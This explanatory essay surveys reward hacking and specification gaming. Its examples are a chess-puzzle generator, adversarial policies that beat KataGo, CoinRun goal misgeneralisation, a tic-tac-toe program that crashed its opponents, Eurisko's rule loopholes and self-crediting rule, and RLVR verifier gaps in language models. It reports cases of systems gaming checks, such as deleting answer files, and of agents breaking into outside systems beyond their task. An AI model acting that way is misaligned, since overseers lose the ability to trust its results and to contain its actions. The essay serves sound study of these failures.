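The team replaced this approach with novelty filters. A position now earned the point only if it differed enough from earlier successful ones and if the network's output had enough entropy. Two positions differed enough if it took at least six edits to turn one's string of symbols into the other's. The filters made training stable, but the network learned to keep the same tactic and rearrange pieces that had nothing to do with the solution. To stop this, the team also compared the solutions, but during training they compared only the first move, so an old idea with a new first move could still pass.

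### Extra queens and pointless checks

The network could also raise its reward and its entropy by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. Without a limit, over 30 per cent of its positions had more of some piece than a player starts with. Such positions can be legal, because pawns can promote, but they are rare in real games and players tend to like them less. The team gave these positions a reward of 0, which cut their share to about 5 per cent. The rule also rejects realistic positions in which a player has just promoted a pawn to a second queen.

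To keep positions realistic in other respects, the team penalised the network for drifting from the model that had only imitated Lichess puzzles. For each symbol, the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) is the trained network's probability for symbol x and q(x) is the original model's. Suppose the original puts a queen on a certain square 1 per cent of the time and the trained network does so 20 per cent of the time. If the other symbols keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is 0.43. With the weight of 0.03 that the team tested, a shift this large on all 64 squares would cost about 0.8 points, most of the reward for a successful puzzle. The team also mixed about 100,000 Lichess puzzles that passed both tests into the training examples.

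Some exploits remained, such as positions the network produced in which the losing side can give a series of meaningless checks. These checks probably raise the score through the horizon effect, since each check and reply pushes the solution deeper into Stockfish's search. They don't make the puzzle's idea more surprising, so this is a case of causal Goodhart.

The repairs required a good deal of manual design. The researchers had to inspect the positions to discover that the network was producing disguised versions of old tactics, and then choose thresholds for three kinds of novelty and weights for the entropy bonus and the drift penalty. With all the filters in place, training was stable for 5,000 steps, but then the network began to swing between higher reward and greater variety. AlphaZero's designers also chose many settings, but they never had to write rules against kinds of wins they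 disliked.

### What the training achieved

Reinforcement learning raised the share of the network's positions that passed both tests from 0.22 per cent to 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent of Lichess's own puzzles. Nearly all of the gain came from more positions being counter-intuitive, while the share with a unique solution stayed at around 20 per cent.

These percentages measure success on the proxy. To find out whether people liked the puzzles, Feng and colleagues asked eight players with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400 to rate 40 of them in random order, from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). Ten came from chess books, ten from Lichess and ten from the trained network, chosen automatically by their score. The last ten came from a booklet for which experienced players had picked the best of the computer-generated puzzles. The average ratings were:

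| Source | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Network, automatic selection | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet, human selection | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The automatically selected puzzles are the best test of the reward. Players found them clearly more creative and more fun than ordinary Lichess puzzles, so the proxy captured something people value. But they scored below the book puzzles on every measure, and lowest of all on realism, which neither of the two tests measures.

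According to the paper's abstract, experts rated the generated puzzles as more creative than those from books. In the table, only the booklet was rated higher than the books, and its lead of 0.09 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.25 for the booklet and 0.39 for the books. Because the study included only puzzles that passed both of the reward's tests, it cannot show how many excellent puzzles the reward would reject.

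To make the booklet, the team generated about 4 million positions by several methods and sorted them by reward. Many high-scoring positions were disappointing because they needed brute calculation, had very long checkmates, or involved a lot of exchanges. The team then wrote detectors for themes from chess literature, such as a retreat that prepares an attack, and people reviewed the 50 highest-scoring positions for each theme. The detectors also made mistakes, such as counting a rook's retreat as an attacking idea when the rook was only preventing checkmate. The team corrected this error but could not find a way to measure whether a theme was central to a puzzle.

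Three well-known chess authors then reviewed the booklet. In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report that all three admired a puzzle in which White leaves both rooks to be captured and then makes a slow queen move to the far corner. They rarely agreed on their other favourites. Their comments were mostly positive, but they found some positions trivial or unrealistic and felt the puzzles lacked the depth of traditional endgame compositions. Jonathan Levitt, a grandmaster, judged the endgames "not yet at a prize-winning level". In *Evaluating AI chess compositions*, an article for the chess news site ChessBase, Colodro (2025) relays the same mixture of praise and criticism. The reviewers chose their favourites from a collection that people had already filtered, so their praise is weak evidence about the network's typical output.

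### A second generator with two different rewards

A September 2026 study by Selkee and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the exact form of the reward. Two of its five authors also worked on the first generator. The study's network uses masked diffusion, which starts with every symbol hidden and fills them in over many steps, in any order. A user can request a theme, such as a fork or a rook endgame, or fix some pieces in advance.

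They trained it with two versions of the reward. Both gave −2 for an illegal position and 0 for a legal one that failed the tests for uniqueness, theme or variety. A position that passed these tests earned 10r in the first run (or 0 if r was negative) and 1 + 20r in the second, where r is the counter-intuitiveness score. The results were:

| Training | Unique solution | Counter-intuitive, among unique positions | Both |
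|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.7% | 0.93% | 0.41% |
| First run | 38.0% | 2.23% | 0.85% |
| Second run | 66.2% | 0.36% | 0.23% |

The second formula gives the network less incentive to find counter-intuitive positions, even though it rewards them more. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the reward by ten under the first formula, from 0.1 to 1, but only by two and a half under the second, from 1.2 to 3. In the second run, positions with a unique solution and the right theme had an average r of less than 0.01, so nearly all of their reward came from the fixed 1 point.

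That average rose slightly during the second run, even though fewer positions reached the threshold of 0.1. For example, if one puzzle in 100 scores 0.2 and the rest score 0.005, the average is about 0.007. If training then moves every score to 0.008, the average rises, but no puzzle counts as counter-intuitive any more.

Selkee and colleagues do not regard the second run as a failure, because they mainly wanted control over the themes. The share of positions with one solution and the requested theme rose from 22.4 to 42.3 per cent under a slightly stricter test of uniqueness. The first run produced more difficult puzzles but lost variety and eventually collapsed, so they used a version saved after 3,500 steps. In the second run, they also made the network build positions around randomly chosen, partly specified best moves, and it trained for 25,000 steps without collapsing. They changed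 several other settings too, so the reward formula alone may not explain the difference. They measured the results with software and did not collect expert ratings.

### What else changes besides the objective

AlphaZero and the puzzle generator share the rules of chess, and Stockfish evaluates the generator's positions with the same kind of evaluation it uses to play. The generator still hacked its reward, so clear rules and strong engines are not enough to prevent reward hacking. However, the two tasks differ in more than their rewards.

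Unlike a program in self-play, the puzzle generator has no improving opponent to exploit its mistakes. Stockfish verifies its solutions but does not learn to recognise pointless checks, so a trick that earns reward keeps earning it until a person changes the reward function.

The generator also has more freedom than a player. AlphaZero has to get a pawn across the board to gain a second queen, while the generator can place one in the position directly. Feng and colleagues tried training the generator from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero was trained, but it never produced a legal position, so it had no successes to learn from.

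Repetition is a separate problem. A chess engine that won every game the same way would still do all its designers asked, but a puzzle generator needs variety. The original reward scored each position on its own, so even a perfect measure of creativity would not have prevented the collapse, because the network could have found one excellent puzzle and repeated it. The collapse therefore shows that the reward left out variety, but it is little evidence about how well the two tests measure creativity. The extra pieces and pointless checks are better evidence about the tests, because they raise a puzzle's score while making the puzzle worse.

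A closer comparison would train the same generator to produce any position with a forced checkmate in three moves. A program can check this exactly by trying every line of play. The network might well repeat itself or fill the board with queens, but neither would be a failure if the designers wanted only a forced checkmate.

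## KataGo's defeats by weak opponents despite an exact reward

Unlike the puzzle generator, a Go program in self-play has an opponent that learns, but that opponent is a copy of the program and has the same weaknesses. In 2022, researchers showed that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, lost most of its games to an opponent that a novice could beat.

KataGo's reward is close to exact. Its search also gives some weight to the score, but this cannot explain the defeats, because KataGo lost heavily. In six sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, it lost by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

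### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a network, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Their method resembles AlphaZero's, but the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from positions where it is to move. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

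These predictions make the adversary's search very different from ordinary self-play. Suppose a trap works only if the opponent makes a terrible reply. A self-play program models its opponent as a copy of itself, so it will try the trap only if it would make that reply too. The adversary will try the trap whenever KataGo's network gives the terrible reply a high probability, even if any other player would easily avoid that mistake.

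The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. They started the adversary from random parameters and first matched it against an early version from KataGo's public training history, so that it had some chance of winning. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they replaced its opponent with a later version or let the opponent search more. KataGo's additional predictions, such as who will own each point, helped the adversary learn from games it lost.

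### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, a setting at which KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary takes one corner and leaves a few weak stones in the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes too early, the adversary passes as well, and the game ends. Tromp-Taylor scoring leaves hopeless stones on the board unless a player captures them, so the empty points around those stones count for neither player, and the adversary's corner is enough to win.

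KataGo lost these games by passing under Tromp-Taylor rules, which had determined its reward in training and which the researchers had configured it to use. Human players would remove the stray stones and give KataGo the game, so one can fairly object that the attack exploits a scoring convention and did not defeat KataGo at Go as people play it.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its permanently safe territory. The patched program won all 1,000 games against the first adversary and was almost as strong as before in ordinary play. When both sides used 2,048 simulations per move, it won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version.

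### Capturing a ring of stones

The team repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary with a different strategy. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures the whole group by filling its last liberty.

The second adversary leads KataGo to build a connected ring of stones around a smaller group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. A competent human would notice the danger and defend, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring is captured. Losing so many stones decides the game under any scoring convention, so the objection to the passing attack does not apply.

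Wang and colleagues reported these results for the cyclic attack, as they call it:

| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

They estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary used only 600. More search helps KataGo, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. With so few games, the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

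For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

Apart from beating KataGo, the adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, another page of the project's website. That test slightly disadvantaged the adversary, because its search predicted his moves as though he were KataGo. Still, the results form a loop that a single rating for each player cannot represent: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

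People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

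The weakness extends beyond one version of KataGo. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both strong programs, without training against either. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win essentially no games against such programs. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Timbers and colleagues, whose trained opponent beat a private copy of AlphaZero in 65 per cent of games at 800 simulations per move.

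### Why self-play did not correct the error

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in 2023 comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, if the total from a stone's eastern neighbour was three and the stone had one liberty of its own, the network would pass a total of four to the west.

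This works for a group that branches like a tree, because each total stops at the end of a branch. In a ring, the total can go round again and count the same liberties twice. If a ring has six liberties left, two laps would give a total of 12, so a group in serious danger would look safe. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. He was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation.

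A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. This is harder to learn, and ordinary games rarely require it. Wu estimates that large rings with no other source of safety occur in fewer than one game in 1,000.

Suppose such a ring appears once in 1,000 games, and the network gives v = 0.98 to a player who goes on to lose. In AlphaGo Zero's loss function, the squared error is (−1 − 0.98)² = 3.92, almost the largest possible. Averaged over 1,000 games, it adds only about 0.004 to the loss. Slightly better estimates of common positions can easily reduce the loss by more than that.

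Self-play may fail to provide even that small correction. If both players use a network that rates the ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it. The ring will often survive, and the result will then seem to confirm the wrong estimate.

A reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss scores each of these games correctly, but a program's expected return also depends on its opponent. KataGo's expected return against an identical copy is about 0 if the compensation for moving second is fair. Against the adversary, at 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo won 2.7% of games and lost 97.3%, for an average return of −0.946. Its average return in self-play is therefore only a proxy for how well it does against all the opponents it might face.

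In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's training, which could sample only a tiny share of Go positions, did not reach such a strategy.

### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack already under way. A network from May 2023, running just 32 simulations per move, won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

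Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

They also trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the convolutional design had caused the problem, this program should have avoided it. They estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 simulations per move.

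The team trained new adversaries against each defended program. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, also reports the result for the December 2023 network at the higher search setting.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Simulations per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
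| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences cannot be ranked from these rows, because the adversaries were trained differently. The separate adversary in the sixth row, for example, was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train its opponent, and its success rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 simulations.

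The defences made attacks harder, and each one worked well against attacks KataGo had already faced. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary if it could search a little. The next adversary then used another variation, such as a ring with a smaller group inside it. Human players see little difference between these variations, and none is much harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general rule.

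The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that concerns convolutional networks. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer program, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may not explore enough. Wu's point that such rings rarely occur fits that view.

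In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from recapturing. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* compares some of the newer attacks to the horizon effect in old chess programs, though the comparison is speculative.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

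It is unclear whether the latest KataGo networks have the same weakness. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks released in March and April 2026, but its update log gives no results against cyclic attacks. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a weakness they all share would barely affect the ratings. By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It does not cover deliberate attacks, and the experiment with the vision transformer suggests that a new design alone will not prevent them.

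### The value network as a proxy

The value estimate that guides KataGo's search is a proxy for winning. It predicts the result well in the kinds of positions that arise in self-play, but poorly when a large ring of stones is in danger of capture.

KataGo's defeats are an example of extremal Goodhart, because its estimate of who is winning fails in positions far outside its usual range. They are also an example of adversarial Goodhart, because an opponent with the opposite goal steers the game towards those positions. Regressional Goodhart explains less, because the errors in cyclic positions are large and consistently in the same direction rather than random.

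KataGo's defeats are not reward hacking, because it would have received −1 for each of them in training. The CoastRunners boat, by contrast, earned more reward by circling.

### The coin at the end of the level

An exact reward may also fail to determine which goal an agent learns. The earlier example of an agent that runs past a coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent played the video game CoinRun, where it had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and it earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else.

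In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. Reaching the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and got the same result. It also found that an agent learned to find coins anywhere if the coin's position in training varied within the last fifth of the level. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

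Their original agent collected the misplaced coin somewhat more often than one that could not detect it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests that a similar advantage in its own agent could come simply from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, so the original agent's advantage may not mean that it had partly learned to seek coins. *CoinRun* also reports that another program learned to pursue the coin after further training, without reward information, on levels where the coin had moved.

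Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, a network that estimates future reward much as KataGo's value network estimates the result of a game. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different parts of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Although the reward was for collecting the coin, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the policy had learned to run right.

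In another game, an agent used keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless.

### Did KataGo lack skill or have the wrong goal?

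A defender of the engines can reply that KataGo's failure was nothing like the CoinRun agent's. KataGo was playing to win but misread the board, as a human player might, whereas the CoinRun agent competently pursued something other than the coin.

Langosco and colleagues draw the same distinction between a failure of capability, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation stops acting effectively, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it remains capable but appears to optimise a different reward. To make this precise, they compare how probable the agent's actions would be under a policy that seeks some goal and under one that does not. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had stopped acting effectively. The calculation is impractical for a game as large as Go.

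KataGo lost less often when it searched more. Its loss rate fell from 97.3 per cent at 4,096 simulations to 72 per cent at ten million. A longer search reaches more finished games, where the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. An agent with the wrong goal should pursue that goal more effectively when it can plan further ahead, so the drop in losses supports the view that KataGo has a gap in its skill rather than the wrong goal.

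Self-play also gives a Go program many chances to distinguish winning from things that usually accompany it. Capturing stones often helps a player win, but a player can capture more stones and still lose. Within a day, AlphaGo Zero had moved beyond its early focus on captures. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level. The reward was exact in both cases, so the difference must lie in the situations that training covered and in what was easiest for each network to learn.

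The defender's reply therefore works for KataGo, but only because the program can use the rules of Go to correct its value network. If a program planned its moves in CoinRun using only the critic's estimates, not the game's actual rewards, more search would make it reach the wall more reliably.

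## A game program that won by crashing its opponents

KataGo's reward would have correctly scored its defeats as losses. In a 1997 contest between tic-tac-toe programs, however, the results were misleading because one program won many of its games without playing well.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which was the final project of a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. Students wrote programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe that requires five in a row on an unlimited board. Most of the programs searched ahead through possible moves, but one used a neural network produced by an evolutionary method, which tests many varied networks and breeds from the ones that score best.

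The network took in the board and returned the coordinates of its move. It won many games by immediately placing a mark extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

The network could output such distant squares because its output units were exponential. If a unit turns an internal value x into the coordinate eˣ, a value of 7 gives about 1,100 and a value of 14 gives about 1.2 million. An opponent that stores a square grid of that width at one byte per square needs 1.2 megabytes in the first case and 1.4 terabytes in the second. Computers of the time typically had tens of megabytes of memory. A program that stored a list of occupied squares instead would have needed only a few bytes for the distant move.

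This is an anecdote rather than an experiment. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, all from researchers who work with evolutionary methods, and published this one 21 years after the class. They do not say how many games the program won or which opponents it faced while evolving. Some of those opponents presumably crashed too, since otherwise selection would not have favoured the distant move.

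### Why a wasted move could pay

The distant move is poor play. It doesn't help build a row of five near the opponent's marks, so it gives up the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the program wins 50 per cent of its games by playing normally, and only 20 per cent after a wasted first move if its opponent keeps running (these numbers are invented). If a share q of its opponents crash, the distant move wins

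q + (1 − q) × 0.2

of its games. This is more than 50 per cent whenever q is above 0.375. If 60 per cent of opponents crash, the program wins 68 per cent of its games, although its chance against an opponent that keeps running has dropped from 50 per cent to 20. Recorded wins and skill at the game are then a hackable pair in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define.

The rule that a crash loses made this possible, but it is sensible. If a crash cancelled the game instead, a losing program could escape defeat by crashing itself. The organisers could have blamed whichever program caused the crash, but then someone would have had to investigate each crash. Limiting how far a move could be from the existing marks would have been simpler.

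The program also had no access to the contest's records or to its opponents' code. Its only output was a pair of coordinates, and on an unlimited board every empty square is a legal move. But the opponents' software reserved memory according to the size of the coordinates, which had no limit, so a move could do damage outside the game. A designer who checked only the list of permitted actions would have wrongly concluded that the program could affect only the board.

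*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this case and the CoastRunners boat as examples of specification gaming. The boat only exploited the way CoastRunners awards points, but the tic-tac-toe program won by making other software fail.

### Move 37 and Eurisko's fleets

A surprising win can also be what the designers hoped for. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised Go experts and proved pivotal to its win, which came under the ordinary rules of Go. Krakovna and colleagues cite the move as the kind of novel solution an agent can find when its task is correctly specified.

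Eurisko's victories are harder to classify. *EURISKO* describes how Lenat used this program, which he developed at Stanford, to enter a tournament based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, and over 100 pages of rules set the costs and limits. The battles needed little skill, so fleet design usually decided them.

Eurisko changed its designs, simulated battles between them and derived new design rules from the results. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* puts the number of battles at about 10,000. Lenat started the program with a fleet of 20 large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be best. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons.

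In a typical battle of the 1981 tournament, the first exchange of fire destroyed 5 of the opponent's 20 ships and 15 of Eurisko's 96. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Later opponents resigned early, one without firing a shot.

Some of the designs depended on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them a crew of 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost no enemy could hit. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only that ship in the front line, repair the rest and restart the battle as often as he liked.

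The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko's new fleet won again. In a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) reports that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes rather than "genuine naval insights", but he did not consider this a failure, because he wanted to win the tournament. A win was therefore an exact reward for him. The organisers presumably wanted a contest between believable fleets, so for them winning under the published rules was only a proxy for good design.

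It is uncertain how much of this Eurisko achieved by itself. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time, deleted rules he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online post, argues that even 40 per cent is probably too much and that Lenat won with Eurisko as a tool. The fleets are therefore weak evidence about what a program finds without help, but they show that a player can defeat the purpose of a contest while obeying all its rules.

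One difference between Eurisko's wins and the tic-tac-toe program's is that Eurisko's didn't depend on one piece of software. Eurisko developed its fleets in its own simulator, but they also won in a tournament that other people ran. The tic-tac-toe program's winning move, a mark a million squares away, would be a wasted turn in a game on paper.

| Surprising win | Recorded result | Would it work with different software? | Did it serve the contest's purpose? |
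|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Win | Yes | Yes |
| Eurisko's fleets | Win | Yes | No |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Win | No | No |

This test works only if the game has rules that exist apart from the program that runs it. Go and Traveller have such rules, but for an Atari game the code is the only complete set of rules. An agent that exploits the Qbert bug gets points that a corrected version would not award, but it breaks no written rule.

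### What a designer could learn from the reward

A designer who saw only the recorded results could not tell these wins apart, since each counts as one win. Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped Lego block on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them. That is slightly too pessimistic for games with written rules, because a designer can detect a win like the tic-tac-toe program's by replaying the game with different software. But a designer could not tell from any replay that Eurisko's fleets were unwelcome, and would have to know what the contest was for.

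The pattern of rewards over time can at least raise suspicion. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project in which Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The software was applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that the landing put no stress on the aircraft or pilot, and awarded a perfect score.

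Fast progress does not prove that something is wrong, however. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and it did so by playing better chess.

In another case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software. They scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct output, which they kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring procedure then gave every candidate a perfect score, so the scores could not show which one was responsible. The researchers learned that the programs were still broken only by inspecting them.

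In the tic-tac-toe contest, a short program could have checked whether each winner had five in a row. It would also have flagged legitimate wins by resignation, so someone would still have needed to review the flagged games. Its main advantage is that it uses the final board, while the reward depended only on who had won.

### What AlphaZero could not do

AlphaZero could not win in a comparable way. It could choose only legal moves, and chess, shogi and Go have boards of fixed size, so no move could contain a number too large for the software. Code that the network could not alter scored the final position according to the rules. In self-play, the opponent was a copy of the same network running in the same system, and no training rule awarded a win for a crash.

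AlphaGo Zero's early resignations were a small exception, because they let the program's own estimate decide the recorded result.

Eurisko at first lacked this separation. The program rated its own rules from 0 to 1,000 by how useful they had been, and one new rule quickly reached 999. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to add because the rules could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

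AlphaZero's clean record is therefore little evidence of what it would do with more freedom. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AlphaZero would interfere with its opponent's software if it could. In games where it can only make legal moves, no interference will occur whether or not it would interfere given the chance. Even millions of such games should leave that person's estimate at 50%.

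AlphaZero's lack of information about computers does not guarantee that it would never interfere. The tic-tac-toe network received only the board as input, so it had no information about its opponents' memory either, yet it won by crashing them. Some networks happened to play distant moves, those networks won more often, and the evolutionary method bred from them.

But the risk also depends on how easily a program can stumble on an exploit. A network with exponential outputs may pick a distant square after a small change in its parameters. If an engine could instead type commands, choosing each character at random from 30, and the only harmful command were 20 characters long, it would type that command about once in 3 × 10²⁹ attempts. Widening the task boundary might therefore make no difference to an engine that starts from random play.

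Those odds do not apply to a system that already knows how to write commands. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, describes how in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those systems lay outside the agents' task.

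## Language models trained on automatically checked answers

A language model has no final board position that shows whether it won, so developers who want to train one by reinforcement learning look for tasks where a program can check each answer. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a verifier compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs the code in the answer against tests. The verifier returns 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Training increases the average reward, which is the share of answers that the verifier accepts.

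A reward from an automatic verifier resembles the win-loss signal of a board game. Nobody has to judge each answer, and an answer that only looks good should earn nothing. Moya and colleagues credit training with this reward for better reasoning in mathematics and coding. But a verifier can accept a wrong answer, and training then reinforces the error as it would a correct solution.

### One training step

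Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) use a simple version of it in *Honesty Is a Race*. The model writes eight answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

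If the verifier accepts three of the eight answers, the average reward is 0.375. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.625, and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.375. Standard GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes them to about 1.29 and −0.77. The group average estimates the reward the model can expect on this problem, so it replaces a value network.

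If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Self-play gives a Go program an equally strong opponent, but developers who use RLVR have to find problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Verifier errors directly affect the update. If one of the three accepted answers is wrong, it still gets an advantage of 0.625, and if one of the five rejected answers is correct, training makes it less likely.

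### What four kinds of check leave out

| Check | What acceptance establishes | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The answer matches the known one | How the model reached it |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Formal proof | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Rubric | A judge thinks the answer meets the listed criteria | Unlisted qualities and the judge's mistakes |

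Checking only the final answer gives an exact reward when the goal is a correct answer, but only a proxy when the goal is sound reasoning, because reasoning with two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as a valid argument. Moya and colleagues cite an experiment in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models often skipped the rule and listed each example's label. The verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels.

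Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that such tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. They trained models to judge Python functions using a reward with the same weakness. A model earned b points for calling a function correct, whether or not it was, and r points for calling it buggy and giving an input on which the function failed. If a model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug earns pr on average, while calling a buggy function correct always earns b.

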